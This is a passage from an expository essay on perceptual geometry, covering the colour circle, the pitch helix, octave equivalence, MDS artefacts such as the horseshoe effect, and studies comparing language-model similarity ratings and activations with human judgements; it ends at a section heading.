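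Carol Krumhansl and Edward Kessler's map of musical keys, also from 1982, combines the two. They played listeners a scale or a few chords to establish a key, then one of the twelve notes, and asked how well the note fitted. This gave twelve ratings for a major key and twelve for a minor key. They shifted these two sets of ratings to every starting note, correlated the resulting 24 profiles, and applied MDS to the correlations. The 24 keys lay on a torus in four dimensions, and Shepard noted that the torus has the same structure as his map of harmonic relations.

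Shifting the listeners' ratings was an assumption, and it guarantees that the correlation between two major keys depends only on the interval between them. Classical MDS therefore puts the keys on circles almost regardless of the ratings. The ratings do determine the order of the keys around the main circle. They could have placed C major next to C sharp major, but they placed it next to G and F. Distances from other sources need not produce a torus. Burgoyne, in *Visualization of Low Dimensional Structure in Tonal Pitch Space*, applied statistical embedding to distances between harmonies that the music theorist Fred Lerdahl had defined by formula, and obtained a more complex structure.

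Scaling gave a different result when the instructions did not mention music. *The 1.06 frequency ratio in the cochlea* describes a study in which Willem Levelt and colleagues played people three musical intervals at a time and asked which pairs were most and least alike. MDS placed the intervals in three dimensions, ordered from narrow to wide along a curve shaped like a parabola. The study does not test the helix directly, because it compared intervals rather than single pitches. The bend is also weak evidence for extra dimensions, because MDS often produces a curve from items that vary along only one dimension.

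### Who hears the octave as a return?

All these models depend on octave equivalence, the idea that notes an octave apart sound alike. This has been surprisingly hard to demonstrate. In *Pitch chroma information is processed in addition to pitch height information*, Wagner, Sturdy and colleagues (2022) quote a summary by Burns in which rats, human infants and musicians show the effect, while starlings, children aged four to nine and adults without musical training do not.

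Wagner and colleagues suspected that height was masking the effect of chroma. Notes close in pitch also sound alike, so people may ignore everything else when height is enough to do the task. The researchers trained participants to respond to some of the twelve notes in one octave and not to others, then tested them without feedback on notes from other octaves. In one version, the correct notes were the lower or the upper half of the octave. A participant can learn this as "respond to low notes", a rule that applies just as easily to a new octave. In another version, the octave was divided into three ranges, for example with the middle six notes correct and the three on each side wrong. No simple rule about height extends from this version to a higher octave, where every note is above the range that was correct before.

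Results from 140 students supported the suspicion. Octave equivalence appeared with three ranges, but height dominated with two. The effect was strongest between neighbouring octaves. Musical training helped people learn the task but did not strengthen their octave equivalence. These results make the earlier failures poor evidence that untrained listeners lack chroma, since a tall, narrow helix would have looked like a line in most of those tasks.

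Cross-cultural evidence is harder to explain away. *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing* (Jacoby, Undurraga and colleagues, 2019) tested 38 musicians and 41 non-musicians in the United States and 43 Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and have little exposure to Western music. Participants heard two pure tones and sang them back. Many tones were far outside their singing range, so they had to choose which notes to sing instead.

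All three groups kept the interval between the tones roughly constant on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the tones are at 800 and 900 Hz and a person sings the first at 160 Hz. They would sing the second at 180 Hz if they kept the ratio the same, and at about 217 Hz if they kept the distance in mels the same. In every group, the logarithmic scale predicted the singing better than the mel scale and the other alternatives. This supports the helix's measure of height, in which equal ratios are equal steps, at least for the small intervals in the experiment.

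The groups differed on chroma. Americans tended to sing notes a whole number of octaves from the ones they heard, musicians much more so than non-musicians. The Tsimane' showed no such tendency, even when Jacoby and colleagues made the task easier, used tones with harmonics, or played three notes instead of two. The more accurate half of the Tsimane' participants, who reproduced intervals about as well as the American non-musicians, did not match chroma either. Spoken feedback after each attempt made little difference.

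Singing is an indirect measure of similarity, so Jacoby and colleagues compared it with ratings. Americans rated the similarity of pairs of melodies in which the last two notes of the second melody had moved down by 10, 12 or 14 semitones. If only height mattered, the rating for 12 should be about halfway between the other two. It was higher, clearly for musicians and slightly for non-musicians. People whose rating for 12 was further above the halfway point also tended to match chroma more often when they sang (a correlation of 0.59). The researchers did not give this task to the Tsimane' because they doubted they could translate the idea of similarity reliably.

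The Tsimane' may hear octaves as alike but not match chroma because they attend only to the interval between notes. They also rarely reproduced the exact pitch of tones within their singing range, and the Americans who did so most also matched chroma most. Jacoby and colleagues think differences in how people understood the task are an unlikely explanation, since telling American non-musicians to match the pitch did not improve their matching. Still, I think a failure to sing octaves is weaker evidence against octave equivalence than a failure to hear them as alike would be.

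The infant studies point the other way. Grasse and Tata (2026), in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music, Drives the Emergence*, cite work in which three-month-old babies were sensitive to both height and chroma, which suggests that the octave needs no musical training. But three months of hearing voices and songs is still experience, so these results don't settle whether culture can strengthen or weaken the effect. (Grasse and Tata's own experiments, on artificial networks, favour learning through a musical task.)

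### One geometry or several?

Brain recordings support separating the two dimensions. Chang, Poeppel and Teng (2025), in *Temporally dissociable neural representations of pitch height and chroma*, trained decoders on brain activity while people listened to different pitches. Height and chroma had different time courses in a network of auditory and frontal areas, and height was more prominent. Grasse and Tata describe a similar MEG result in non-musicians, where height could be decoded first, then chroma briefly, then height again. However, a decoder can find chroma information that the listener doesn't use. With ordinary musical notes, it may also be picking up physical overlap between notes an octave apart, since the lower note contains all the harmonics of the higher one.

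Listeners do not always judge pitch direction by height. In *Incongruent pitch cues are associated with increased activation and functional connectivity*, chroma moved one way and height the other, and listeners relied mainly on chroma to judge the direction. McPherson and McDermott (2017), in *Diversity in pitch perception revealed by task dependence*, question whether a single process underlies pitch. They made sounds whose components do not belong to one harmonic series, and found that this disrupted some abilities, such as recognising musical intervals and voices, much more than others.

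Marjieh, Griffiths and Jacoby (2025) state their conclusion about geometry in the title of their preprint, *Composite Representations Lead to Multiple Geometrical Approximations to the Structure of Musical Pitch*. The 2023 version had a blunter title, *Musical pitch has multiple psychological geometries*. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* describes similarity ratings that members of the same group collected for 25 tones with harmonics, spaced a semitone apart over the two octaves from middle C. Of the 300 possible pairs, 13 are exactly an octave apart, so before fitting any shape, an analyst can check directly whether similarity rises again at the octave.

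A helix could be an artefact of averaging, because its squared distance is the sum of a part for a circle (chroma) and a part for a line (height). Suppose half of a group hears only chroma and the other half hears only height. Averaging their squared distances gives 2r² sin²(πΔ) + h²Δ²/2, which is the formula for a helix with r and h both divided by √2. Classical MDS of the group's data would recover a helix, although no one in the group hears pitch that way. The same would happen with a single person who attended to chroma on half the trials and height on the rest. Mapping each listener separately would reveal the first case, but detecting the second requires comparing the same listener's judgements across trials or tasks.

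## Do language models reproduce the colour circle and the pitch helix?

Researchers can look for these shapes in a language model in two ways. They can ask the model to rate how alike two colours or two notes are and then scale the ratings, or they can record its activation for each colour or note and measure the distances between activations. The first method measures behaviour, as the classic studies of people did, while the second is closer to recording a brain. So far, models' ratings have reproduced the colour circle and a rise in similarity at the octave, but the distances between their activations have matched human colour perception only weakly.

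### Ratings on request

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Raja Marjieh and four colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs in six sensory domains. The models received only text, not colours or sounds. Each prompt described the task, gave three example pairs with their human ratings, and then gave the pair to rate. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with human data.

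| Domain | Description in the prompt | Items | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | frequency in hertz | 25 | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | level in decibels | 8 | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | hex code | 14 | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | phonetic symbol | 16 | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | word or phrase | 10 | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | name of the instrument | 12 | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

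The three highest correlations are in the domains where the prompts gave numbers. The loudness tones, for example, ran from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, and anyone can rank the pairs sensibly by subtracting one number from the other, without knowing anything about hearing. The correlations are lower for stimuli such as an oboe or a dose of quinine, where the prompts gave no numbers to subtract.

Noise in the human data explains part of the difference. Marjieh and colleagues could check this only for pitch and consonants, where they had collected the data themselves. Ratings from one half of the participants correlated with ratings from the other half at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants. By that standard, GPT-4 did about as well as possible given this noise in both domains.

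The pitch and consonant data were also the only ones that were new to the models. The other four sets had been in print for years, and the colour set is Ekman's table from 1954. A model could not simply have reproduced that table, because Ekman listed wavelengths and the prompts gave hex codes. But the models were certainly trained on a great deal of text about colour and music, which often describes hue circles and octaves.

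GPT-4's improvement over the two older models seems to come from something more general than images, though OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text. If the images explained its colour ratings, its lead should be largest for colour, but its correlation was higher than the older models' average by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch, 0.16 for taste and 0.14 for consonants.

### What the prompts gave away

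MDS of GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel. Marjieh and colleagues used 23 colours for this map, interpolating some between Ekman's 14 to cover the wheel better, so it is not a like-for-like comparison with the map from Ekman's observers.

The hex codes are a bigger concern. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so #FF0000 is full red with no green or blue. If 1 stands for a full amount, the six purest colours are red (1, 0, 0), yellow (1, 1, 0), green (0, 1, 0), cyan (0, 1, 1), blue (0, 0, 1) and magenta (1, 0, 1). Neighbours in this list are at distance 1, as are magenta and red. Colours two steps apart are at distance √2, and opposite colours are at √3. Classical MDS of these distances gives eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0.5 and three zeros, so the colours form a regular hexagon in hue order, with a slight zigzag out of the plane.

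A program that only measured distances between hex codes would therefore produce a colour circle, so a circle obtained from hex codes needs a control for this. Ekman's circle did not need that control, because distances between his wavelengths would not produce a circle.

For pitch, the prompts gave each frequency in hertz to many decimal places, so two notes an octave apart appeared as a number and its exact double. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ratings for all pairs separated by the same interval. In the models, as in people, similarity fell as the interval grew but jumped at exactly 12 semitones, which is direct evidence of an octave effect. The correlation of 0.92 doesn't show this effect directly, because so few of the pairs are octaves that a model rating notes purely by closeness in pitch would probably get a high correlation too.

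The published helix comes from GPT-3's ratings and has one turn per 12 semitones. Before running MDS, the researchers averaged along the table's sub-diagonals, replacing each rating with the mean for its interval. Similarity then depends on the interval alone, which by itself pushes MDS towards regular curves, so the jump in similarity at the octave is better evidence than the neatness of the helix. The human ratings came from online participants in the United States, so the models reproduced pitch as Western listeners judge it. The Tsimane' might well have given different ratings.

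When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios for notes, and hue and brightness for colours. The model evidently had these concepts available, but its explanations don't establish that it used them to produce the ratings.

The same group also had people and models choose the best of 15 colour names for each of 330 colour samples. They scored agreement between two sets of choices with an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against English speakers, whereas two groups of English speakers from different experiments scored about 0.75 against each other. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent choice for 46 of the samples, but people's for only 15. So a model can rate the similarity of 14 pure hues very much as people do and still place the boundaries between colours differently.

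An earlier experiment makes it unlikely that models only recall memorised pairs of colour codes and names. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes how a model was given sixty pairs of RGB codes and colour names from a limited part of the spectrum, then asked to name codes from a different part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. The experimenters then reassigned the names systematically, so that the relations between colours stayed the same but the pairings were new. The model scored 36 percent, although a memorised list of codes and names would have been useless. Both scores are low, partly because only exact matches counted, so "wine" was marked wrong when the answer was "dark red".

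### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, supplied the missing control. In their data, 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour-blindness had rated pairs drawn from 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, this time with no human ratings as examples. For comparison, the researchers also computed distances in RGB and in CIE-LAB, a standard colour space designed to make equal distances look about equally different.

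They first correlated each table with the ratings from people with normal vision. Then they set a harder test, which was to match the colours in two tables without knowing which colour was which. Their method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, looks for the assignment Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

D contains the human dissimilarities and D′ contains the model's, and Γᵢₖ is the weight matching human colour i to model colour k. If i matches k and j matches l, then i and j should be about as far apart as k and l. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times and kept the best. They used the colour names only at the end, to count correct matches.

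| Compared with people with normal vision | Rank correlation | Colours correctly matched, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIE-LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |

Random matching would get one colour right on average. Distances between RGB values matched only five colours correctly, so GPT-4 was clearly doing more than subtracting hex codes. Its results were similar, with slightly fewer matches, when it was given colour patches instead of codes.

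Passing this test takes more than a shared circle. If 93 colours lay evenly around a ring, 186 assignments would fit equally well, because the ring can turn to 93 positions and each has a mirror image, but only one assignment would be right. The method finds it only when the two structures also share irregularities, such as which hues lie close together. GPT-4's ratings shared enough of these irregularities with people's ratings to pass.

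The number of correct matches is a poor measure of how similar two structures are, though. CIE-LAB correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does and better than GPT-3.5, yet it matches fewer colours than either. Even the colour-blind participants matched those with normal vision on only 7 colours. A modest distortion of the whole structure seems enough to make the matching fail.

CIE-LAB is also an imperfect stand-in for human perception. Its formula for colour difference works best for small differences, and most of the 93 colours are very different from one another. People's own ratings correlate with CIE-LAB at only 0.71, so a representation that differs from CIE-LAB may still be close to what people report.

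### Models that look at pictures

Newer work uses models that take images as input. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, showed such models photographs of 360 rocks and asked them to rate the similarity of each of the 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They ran nonmetric MDS on the ratings in eight dimensions, the number an earlier study had used for human ratings of the same rocks. They then rotated each map to match eight human dimensions as closely as possible, including lightness, grain size and shininess.

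They also tested whether the maps could predict how people categorise rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten categories. A standard theory of categorisation holds that people put a rock in a category according to its total similarity to the members they have seen, where similarity falls off exponentially with distance on the map. The researchers fitted this theory to people's choices using each map in turn, with only three adjustable numbers.

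| Source of the map | Mean correlation with human dimensions | Variance explained in people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP (distances between vectors) | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 (distances between vectors) | 0.54 | 55.0% |

The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's choices better than the map from people's own ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings are a cleaner version of human perception. Sparse human data could also explain much of the difference, since most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. When the researchers added five further dimensions from human ratings and allowed the weights on all the dimensions to vary, the gap nearly closed, at 92.8 percent for GPT-4o and 92.1 percent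 for the human map.

Qwen's map matched the human dimensions most closely, but it predicted choices much worse than GPT-4o's did. A good average correlation across axes therefore doesn't guarantee that a map is useful for explaining behaviour.

The models had most trouble with colour. GPT-4o's map correlated with people's at 0.93 on lightness but only 0.32 on the red-green dimension. When the researchers used ten dimensions instead of eight and rotated the map again, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80. The ratings had contained the red-green information, but the eight-dimensional map captured little of it. Stopping at eight dimensions would have led to the wrong conclusion that GPT-4o's ratings reflected little about hue.

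### Colour in the activations

None of these results concerns what happens inside a model, but an early study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) did look inside. It found that text-only models recover part of the layout of CIE-LAB, according to the summary in Igali and Shamoi's *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026). The most detailed recent study is less encouraging.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used five text-only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and one vision-language model. Its main data were descriptions that people wrote for particular colours. One set has 8,521 plain descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green", and another has 21,364 more inventive ones in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night". The study also used 122 standard colour samples from the Munsell system.

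At each layer, they averaged the activations over each description's tokens and computed the cosine distance between every pair of descriptions. They used a bell-shaped function to turn these distances, and the CIE-LAB distances between the colours, into similarities. They then compared the two sets of similarities using CKA, an alignment score that runs from 0 to 1. The results below are averages over five random samples of 122 English descriptions.

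| Model | Highest CKA | Layer of the highest | CKA at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | 4 on average | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

These scores are low, given that a circle flattened onto a line still has a CKA of 0.71 with the original circle. The true values may be even lower, because CKA tends to be higher in small samples. Llama's last-layer score is 0.14 with 122 descriptions but 0.07 with up to a thousand.

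Loyola and colleagues say alignment is best in the early to intermediate layers. In three of the five models, however, it is best at layer 0, before the model has done any processing. Each token's vector at that layer is fixed regardless of context, so "dark green" is represented by the mean of the vectors for "dark" and "green".

Shared words could therefore explain some of the alignment. If the vectors for "dark", "light", "green" and "red" were all of length one and at right angles, they would contain no information about which colours are alike. "Dark green" and "light green" would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share a word, while "dark green" and "light red" would have a similarity of 0. Colours that people call green are close together in CIE-LAB, so shared words alone would produce some alignment. A control that scored descriptions only by the words they share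 would show how much, but the study does not report one.

The effect of basic colour terms fits this explanation. Loyola and colleagues separated English descriptions that contain a basic colour term, such as "bright red", from those that do not, such as "dull teal". In the four models with enough data, the highest CKA was 0.31 to 0.40 with a basic term, about four times the 0.07 to 0.10 without one. They infer that alignment with perception arises mainly when a description names a standard colour category. But English has only eleven such categories, so these descriptions are also the most likely to share words.

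*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in models of the CLIP type, which place words and pictures in one space. The study compared the colours that 316 people and 162 models chose as the best match for 100 words, from the 480 colours on a board game's grid. The models' choices were close to people's for concrete words, such as foods and plants, but far off for abstract ones, for which the models often defaulted to blue. These models compared words with actual patches of colour, so shared vocabulary cannot explain their agreement with people.

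The low scores are also hard to interpret because a description rarely identifies a colour exactly. If two people write "green" for two quite different greens, a language model will compute the same activation for both, as would any text-only system. A useful comparison would be how well people could reconstruct the colours from the same descriptions. Without it, we can't tell how far 0.25 falls below the best possible score.

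Loyola and colleagues also compared languages with one another. For matching colours, the average CKA between the tables from two languages was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0 and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages and only weakly tied to perception. This is plausible, but comparing these scores with the CIE-LAB scores is risky because small samples raise CKA. Most of the languages have fewer than 450 descriptions, so the matched samples must be fairly small.

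A ring can appear in a model's vectors if the researcher chooses the colours with that in mind. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, put English colour names into a sentence and obtained a vector for each from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a passage into a single vector. The first three principal components showed a rough, bent loop, with the names in hue order from red through purple, blue, green and yellow back to red. They had already removed colours with low saturation or high brightness, names that did not obviously refer to a colour, and some outliers. Ekman had selected his lights in a similar way. Loyola's descriptions include greys, browns and pastels, and CIE-LAB measures differences in lightness as well as hue, so a loop for pure hues is compatible with a low CKA for colours in general.

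The drop in alignment towards the output is better established than the starting level, since it appears in all five models and with matched samples. Loyola and colleagues attribute it to the later layers' role in predicting the next token, for which fine differences between shades rarely matter. Igali and Shamoi found a similar drop in some image-processing networks when they compared eleven with a model of human colour categories fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. In networks trained to match pictures with text, agreement with the human categories started high and declined steadily through the layers. In networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, the agreement lasted to the final layer. The training task is a natural explanation, since filling in a missing patch means reproducing its exact colour, but it may not be the only one, because the networks also differed in size and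 training data.

### Does alignment predict performance?

If alignment with CIE-LAB affected how well a model handles colour, layers with more of it should be more useful for tasks involving colour. Loyola and colleagues claim that they are, but their own tables do not support this. They trained linear probes at different layers on tasks such as telling warm colours from cool ones, and report an accuracy of 96.7 percent for Mistral "exactly where perceptual alignment peaks". That accuracy comes from layer 6, but alignment is highest at layer 0 in Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Llama's best accuracy (95.0 percent) is at layer 4 and Qwen's (90.8 percent) is at layer 2.

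Their main correlation between alignment and accuracy is 0.70 (p = 0.035), from one model (Llama), one data set and one task. A correlation of 0.70 has that p-value with about nine data points, so they seem to have computed it across nine layers. Neighbouring layers are alike, so the nine provide less evidence than nine independent observations would.

The 0.70 correlation is also one of 120 that the researchers computed, for four measures of alignment, five tasks and six pairings of model and data set. Of these, 15 (12.5 percent) were significant, compared with about 6 expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged 0.38. If the others also rest on about nine layers, unrelated numbers would give an average of 0.29. There may be a real relationship in these data, but it is weak, and 0.70 overstates it.

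The probes' high accuracy is more interesting than the correlation. A linear probe can separate warm from cool descriptions almost perfectly, even though the distances between their activations hardly resemble perceptual distances. This is partly because the task is easy, since a probe that detects a handful of words like "red" and "orange" will get most descriptions right. But it does show that hue can be easy to read from activations while having little influence on the distances between them.

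### Pitch in networks that process sound

Grasse and Tata ran the corresponding test for pitch, using networks that take in sound instead of text. They played the networks notes from three octaves on 30 instruments (10 flutes, 10 guitars and 10 keyboards) and computed the dissimilarity between the activations for every pair of notes. They then checked how well two hypothetical dissimilarity tables predicted each network's results. Dissimilarity depends only on the difference in pitch height in the first table, and only on chroma in the second, so that all Cs are identical.

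They started with five networks that other groups had trained: two on unlabelled speech recordings, one to transcribe and translate speech, one on unlabelled music, and one to classify sounds of all kinds. Pitch height appeared in all five to some degree, but chroma appeared in none, not even the network trained on music.

Grasse and Tata then trained the two speech networks further. Adding 460 hours of music, again without labels, did not produce chroma, but training the networks to transcribe piano recordings did. To check whether any training with labels would have this effect, they also tested versions of the same two networks that had learned to transcribe speech, and found no chroma.

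The labels for the piano task treated the 88 keys as separate, so they did not indicate that one C is related to another. Grasse and Tata conclude that chroma develops to support musical tasks and that hearing music is not enough. That conclusion may be too broad. Notes an octave apart share many harmonics, which makes them the easiest to confuse, so a network that must decide which keys are down has to learn to tell them apart. Learning to sing or to recognise a tune in a new key might not have the same effect. The result also comes from only two networks.

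GPT-4 rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar without ever having heard a note, while a network trained on hours of music showed no sign of the octave. This is probably because octaves are explained in text but not in recordings. People blind from birth can learn about colour from language in much the same way. But GPT-4 was measured by its ratings and the music network by distances between its representations. The music network may have contained information about chroma that had too little effect on those distances to be detected.

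### How a model can rate well and match badly

The effect of such hidden information on CKA is easy to calculate. Suppose that the table of similarities between a model's activations is the sum of two parts. One part matches the similarities between colours perfectly. The other reflects everything else about the descriptions, such as their length, grammar and style, and is unrelated to colour. If the second part is k times as large as the first, the simplest form of CKA between the activations and the colours is

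CKA = 1 / √(1 + k²)

When the parts are equal, the score is 0.71. When the unrelated part is 3.9 times as large, it is 0.25, about the best that the language models achieved. Yet the model in this example represents colour perfectly, and if colour has its own directions in the activations, a linear probe can read it without error. (Loyola and colleagues used a more complicated form of CKA, so the exact numbers would differ.)

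When someone asks a model how similar two colours are, however, the model receives both colours and the question together, so its later layers can use the relevant directions and ignore the rest. Sanders and colleagues suggest a similar reason why models that rated pairs of rocks performed better than networks like CLIP, which processed each picture separately. But they compared different networks, so their results do not isolate this cause.

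A model can produce ratings that scale to a circle without having a circle anywhere inside it. It could draw on many separate facts, like the comparisons between colours that Marmor found in a dictionary. MDS would arrange the ratings in a ring whether the model had stored those facts as a ring or as a list. The ratings are therefore evidence of what a model can learn from text and report on request, but not of how it stores what it has learned.

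The weak alignment of activations also supports only a limited claim, that these models do not separate colour descriptions mainly by colour. The models may still represent colour in detail. Their results are also not directly comparable with GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than any that Loyola and colleagues examined. It received exact codes where theirs received loose descriptions, and researchers compared its ratings with people's ratings instead of with CIE-LAB. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

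A fairer test would take both measurements from one model on the same colours. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They gave three open vision-language models images of shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel used in graphics software, and averaged the activations for each hue. The averages formed a closed loop in all three models, but any representation that changes smoothly with hue would do this, because hues form a closed loop. The uneven spacing of the loop is more informative, with the greens bunched tightly together.

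They then gave the models a colour and asked which of 4 to 12 labelled squares was most like it. They measured a model's confidence as the gap between its score for the answer it chose and its average score for the others. This confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how far the chosen square stood out from the rest in the activations, and at 0.60 to 0.66 when the same calculation used distances around the colour wheel. Both measures predicted which square a model would choose about equally well, around 70 percent of the time.

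At least for hue in these three models, the uneven spacing of the activations is related to the models' judgements. A researcher who scored the activations only against the colour wheel would have counted that unevenness as error. However, the colour wheel is a cruder standard than CIE-LAB. The correlation with confidence also does not show that the models use these distances, and showing that would require an experiment that changes the activations.

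## What does a circle or a horseshoe prove?

Hues form a loop, so any representation that changes smoothly with hue will form one too. Curves are harder to interpret when nobody knows beforehand what shape to expect. A map can show an arc even when the items differ only along a straight line, and some scaling methods produce a ring from data with no structure. A ring in a language model's activations can also be real but have a simple cause, such as how often certain words occur together.

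### How a line becomes a horseshoe

Take four items at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Given the true distances, classical MDS produces a single non-zero eigenvalue of 5 and puts the items back on a line. Now suppose that the measurements cannot go above 2. Only one of the six distances changes, since the two end items are 3 apart and every other pair is within 2. But the eigenvalues become 2.93, 1.25, 0 and −0.43, and the best two-dimensional map is no longer a line:

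| Item | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.03 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.56 |

The items now form a U. On a line, the two ends must be farther apart than any other pair, but in the capped data item 0 is equally far from items 2 and 3. Bending the line makes those two distances nearly equal, at 2.01 and 2.06 on the map. The negative eigenvalue means that no Euclidean map can match the capped distances exactly, so the U is an approximation.

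Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Diaconis and colleagues trace its discovery to David Kendall's work on putting archaeological finds in order, and note that there are hundreds of examples. Ecologists often see it when they compare sites by the species found there. At one lake, the sites formed a horseshoe that followed distance from the water. The measured difference between sites has a natural cap, because two sites with no species in common are as different as the measure allows, however far apart they are.

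Ratings also cap the distances, since a person who has given one pair the lowest possible similarity can't rate another pair any lower. The horseshoe bends further as more of the distances approach the cap, as a simulated example in EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* shows.

With more items and a lower cap, the ends can turn towards each other. Suppose seven items stand in a row, each with a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its immediate neighbours and 0 to everything else. The two-dimensional map of these items looks like a ring with a gap in it. The first item is 1.29 from the fourth but only 0.92 from the last, although its similarity to both is 0.

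The data contain no such return, because a cap can make long distances equal but can't make the longest ones shorter than the rest. You can therefore tell a circle from a horseshoe by checking whether similarities in the original table rise again towards the far end. In Ekman's colour data, similarity to violet rises again towards red, as expected for a circle.

Methods that use only ranks have a different weakness. Bending a line into a half-circle preserves the order of the distances between its points, so a nonmetric program can bend a line this far without raising the stress. With an extra dimension, it will use the bend to fit noise in the data. Shepard (1974), in *Representation of Structure in Similarity Data*, discussed the C-shaped and S-shaped curves that result. In such cases, a lower stress in two dimensions than in one is poor evidence for a second dimension.

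### Two parties, two horseshoes

Diaconis and colleagues explained the effect mathematically after finding it in the voting records of the 2005 United States House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90 percent of the roll calls and defined the distance between two members, d, as roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. They then converted it into a dissimilarity:

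P = 1 − exp(−d)

For small distances, P is almost equal to d, but it grows more slowly as d increases. Diaconis and colleagues chose this exponential kernel because they trusted small distances more than large ones. Classical MDS in three dimensions gave two horseshoes, one for each party.

The first three eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The first dimension, by far the largest, separates Democrats from Republicans. The second and third are about equal, and each mainly spreads out the members of one party. Diaconis and colleagues obtained the same pattern from a model in which each party's members stand at equal intervals along a line and the two parties are a fixed distance apart. The model has no second political dimension within either party, so the curves can arise without one.

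For a single line of items with this kernel, the first axis of the map is close to a sine wave that rises from one end of the line to the other. The second is close to a cosine wave that is high at both ends and low in the middle (or the reverse). Plotting one against the other gives the horseshoe. In a follow-up, Jan de Leeuw showed that some of these results hold without the continuous approximation that Diaconis and colleagues used. The table is totally positive, which guarantees that the first axis only rises and the second changes direction once, so the plot is always a horseshoe.

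Someone who didn't know this might look for a political meaning in the second axis, and wonder what a party's moderates and its most extreme members have in common. But the order along a horseshoe is usually informative, even though the bend is not. When Diaconis and colleagues listed the members in the map's order, disagreement with the member at one end rose steadily towards the other.

The order also mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group that scores members on 20 votes a year. In one exception, two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, were both rated 15 percent but were 125 places apart on the map. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the 20 votes, but never on the same ones. The map shows who votes with whom, which is not quite the same as ideology.

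### When the curve is really there

Diaconis and colleagues got a similar picture when they applied PCA directly to the votes, without the exponential kernel. A small example shows why. Suppose four members stand in order from left to right, and each of three bills splits the row at a different point. If 1 is a vote with the right-hand side and 0 is a vote with the left, the four voting records are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

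Each member differs from the next on exactly one bill, a different one each time. If we treat the records as points in space, each step is therefore at a right angle to the one before. The two end members disagree on three bills, but the straight-line distance between them is only √3, or about 1.73. PCA gives eigenvalues of 1.71, 0.5 and 0.29, and the four members form a U when plotted on the first two components.

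This U differs from the one the cap produced because there is no negative eigenvalue and the four points really do lie on a bent path in the space of votes. The plot is accurate, and an analyst would go wrong only by concluding that the members differ in two ways or that the path is part of a circle.

Interpretability researchers mostly face this second situation. PCA on activations starts from real points and projects them onto a plane, so it can't bend a straight row of points. But it can hide a gap by placing points close together that are far apart in the full space. In the row of seven items, every pair of non-neighbours is 1.41 apart in the full space, including the first and last items. The two ends are closer to each other than to the middle only in the projection.

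A curve in a PCA plot of activations therefore normally reflects some curve in the activations, but that curve may not be a cycle. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, define a manifold's intrinsic dimension as the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which may be smaller than the dimension of the surrounding space. An arc and a circle both have an intrinsic dimension of one and need a plane to lie in, but only the circle is closed.

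### The curve of musical intervals

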